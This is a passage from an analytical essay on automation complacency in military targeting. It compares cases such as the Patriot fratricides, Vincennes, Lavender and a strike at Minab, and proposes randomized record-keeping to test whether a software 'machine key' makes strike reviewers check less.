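If their description is right, the software would help only after a person had become suspicious, which is a serious weakness. In Kunar's mammogram experiment, students who could choose when to see the machine's marks did worse than those who always saw them. A machine key would check every strike, whether or not anyone asked for a check.

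Whether AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, as Albergotti suggests, depends on what information it used. Software that compared recent images with old ones might well have detected the new walls, but software that looked up schools in the military's own database would have missed the school for the same reason the reviewers did. In the second case, adding a machine key would have made the process look safer without protecting these children.

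By June, the United States had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base, but it had not admitted harming civilians. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility or released the findings of its investigation, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet* (2026).

### Telling complacency from time pressure and orders

A commander may approve a strike quickly because there is no time, because superiors have ordered or trained people to do so, or because a machine seems to have done the checking already. Most of these cases involve at least one of the first two reasons, which makes complacency hard to detect.

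| Case | Time for the decision | Orders and training | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Tornado | About a minute | React quickly and trust the system | Sent a transponder query and got no reply |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | Short, exact time unknown | Keep launchers on standby until ordered | The officer did not realise that "ready" meant "fire" |
| Vincennes | Less than a minute at the end | Defend the ship without waiting for the enemy to shoot first | The adviser did not look at his altitude readout |
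| Lavender | About 20 seconds, by a disputed account | Disputed | The target's sex, by the same account |
| Minab | Usually 24 to 48 hours for the last review | Unknown | Unknown |

The remedies differ as well. If people check too little because they lack time, giving them more will help. If their orders are the problem, extra time will change little until the orders change. If they are complacent, they will go on checking too little even with enough time and orders to be thorough. The Minab strike is the only one of the five cases in which reviewers should have had plenty of time, so a full account of what they did would be more useful here than another study of a one-minute decision. But it would be evidence about complacency towards a machine only if the reviewers believed that software had already checked the target.

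### The records that would settle the question

Inquiries follow disasters, so they leave out the occasions when someone looked at the screen, had doubts and did not fire. Nobody has published a count of wrongful strikes that human reviewers stopped in any of these campaigns, or a comparison with similar decisions made without the machine. Such a comparison would hardly be possible for Patriot, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage the interception by hand.

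A force that introduced a machine key could collect the missing figures. For every proposed strike, it would need to record when the commander opened the file, which items they looked at, when they decided, and what they decided before the machine acted. The same record would need to include the machine's result and anything the force later learned about who was at the target. The force should start recording several months before introducing the key, to get a baseline.

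This is not technically difficult. In 1988 investigators used the Vincennes's data tapes to reconstruct the engagement second by second and compare it with what the crew remembered. Maven already lets staff plan a strike within a single program, which could presumably log the time they spend on each file.

Review times and refusal rates are the easiest figures to collect, but they can be misread. Suppose that after a military adds a machine key, the average review falls from ten minutes to six, and commanders refuse 3% of proposed strikes instead of 5%. The commanders may have become complacent. But planners may also have started running the software themselves and dropping the worst proposals, leaving commanders fewer strikes to refuse. A busier period of fighting could also have shortened the reviews.

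To rule out such explanations, the force could give units the key in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting. A panel of officers and lawyers would re-examine a random sample of the strikes that commanders in both groups had approved, including those the machine blocked. The panel should see only the information available at the time and should not know which group approved each strike.

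If 1% of approved strikes were wrongful without the key, the panel would need about 2,300 files from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. Reviewing that many is a lot of work but possible in a war with thousands of targets. Planted files would reduce the number needed, because the force would already know which were wrongful.

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its Patriot report, and the full version is classified. But a force could publish its refusal rates, review times and the panel's results without naming any targets.
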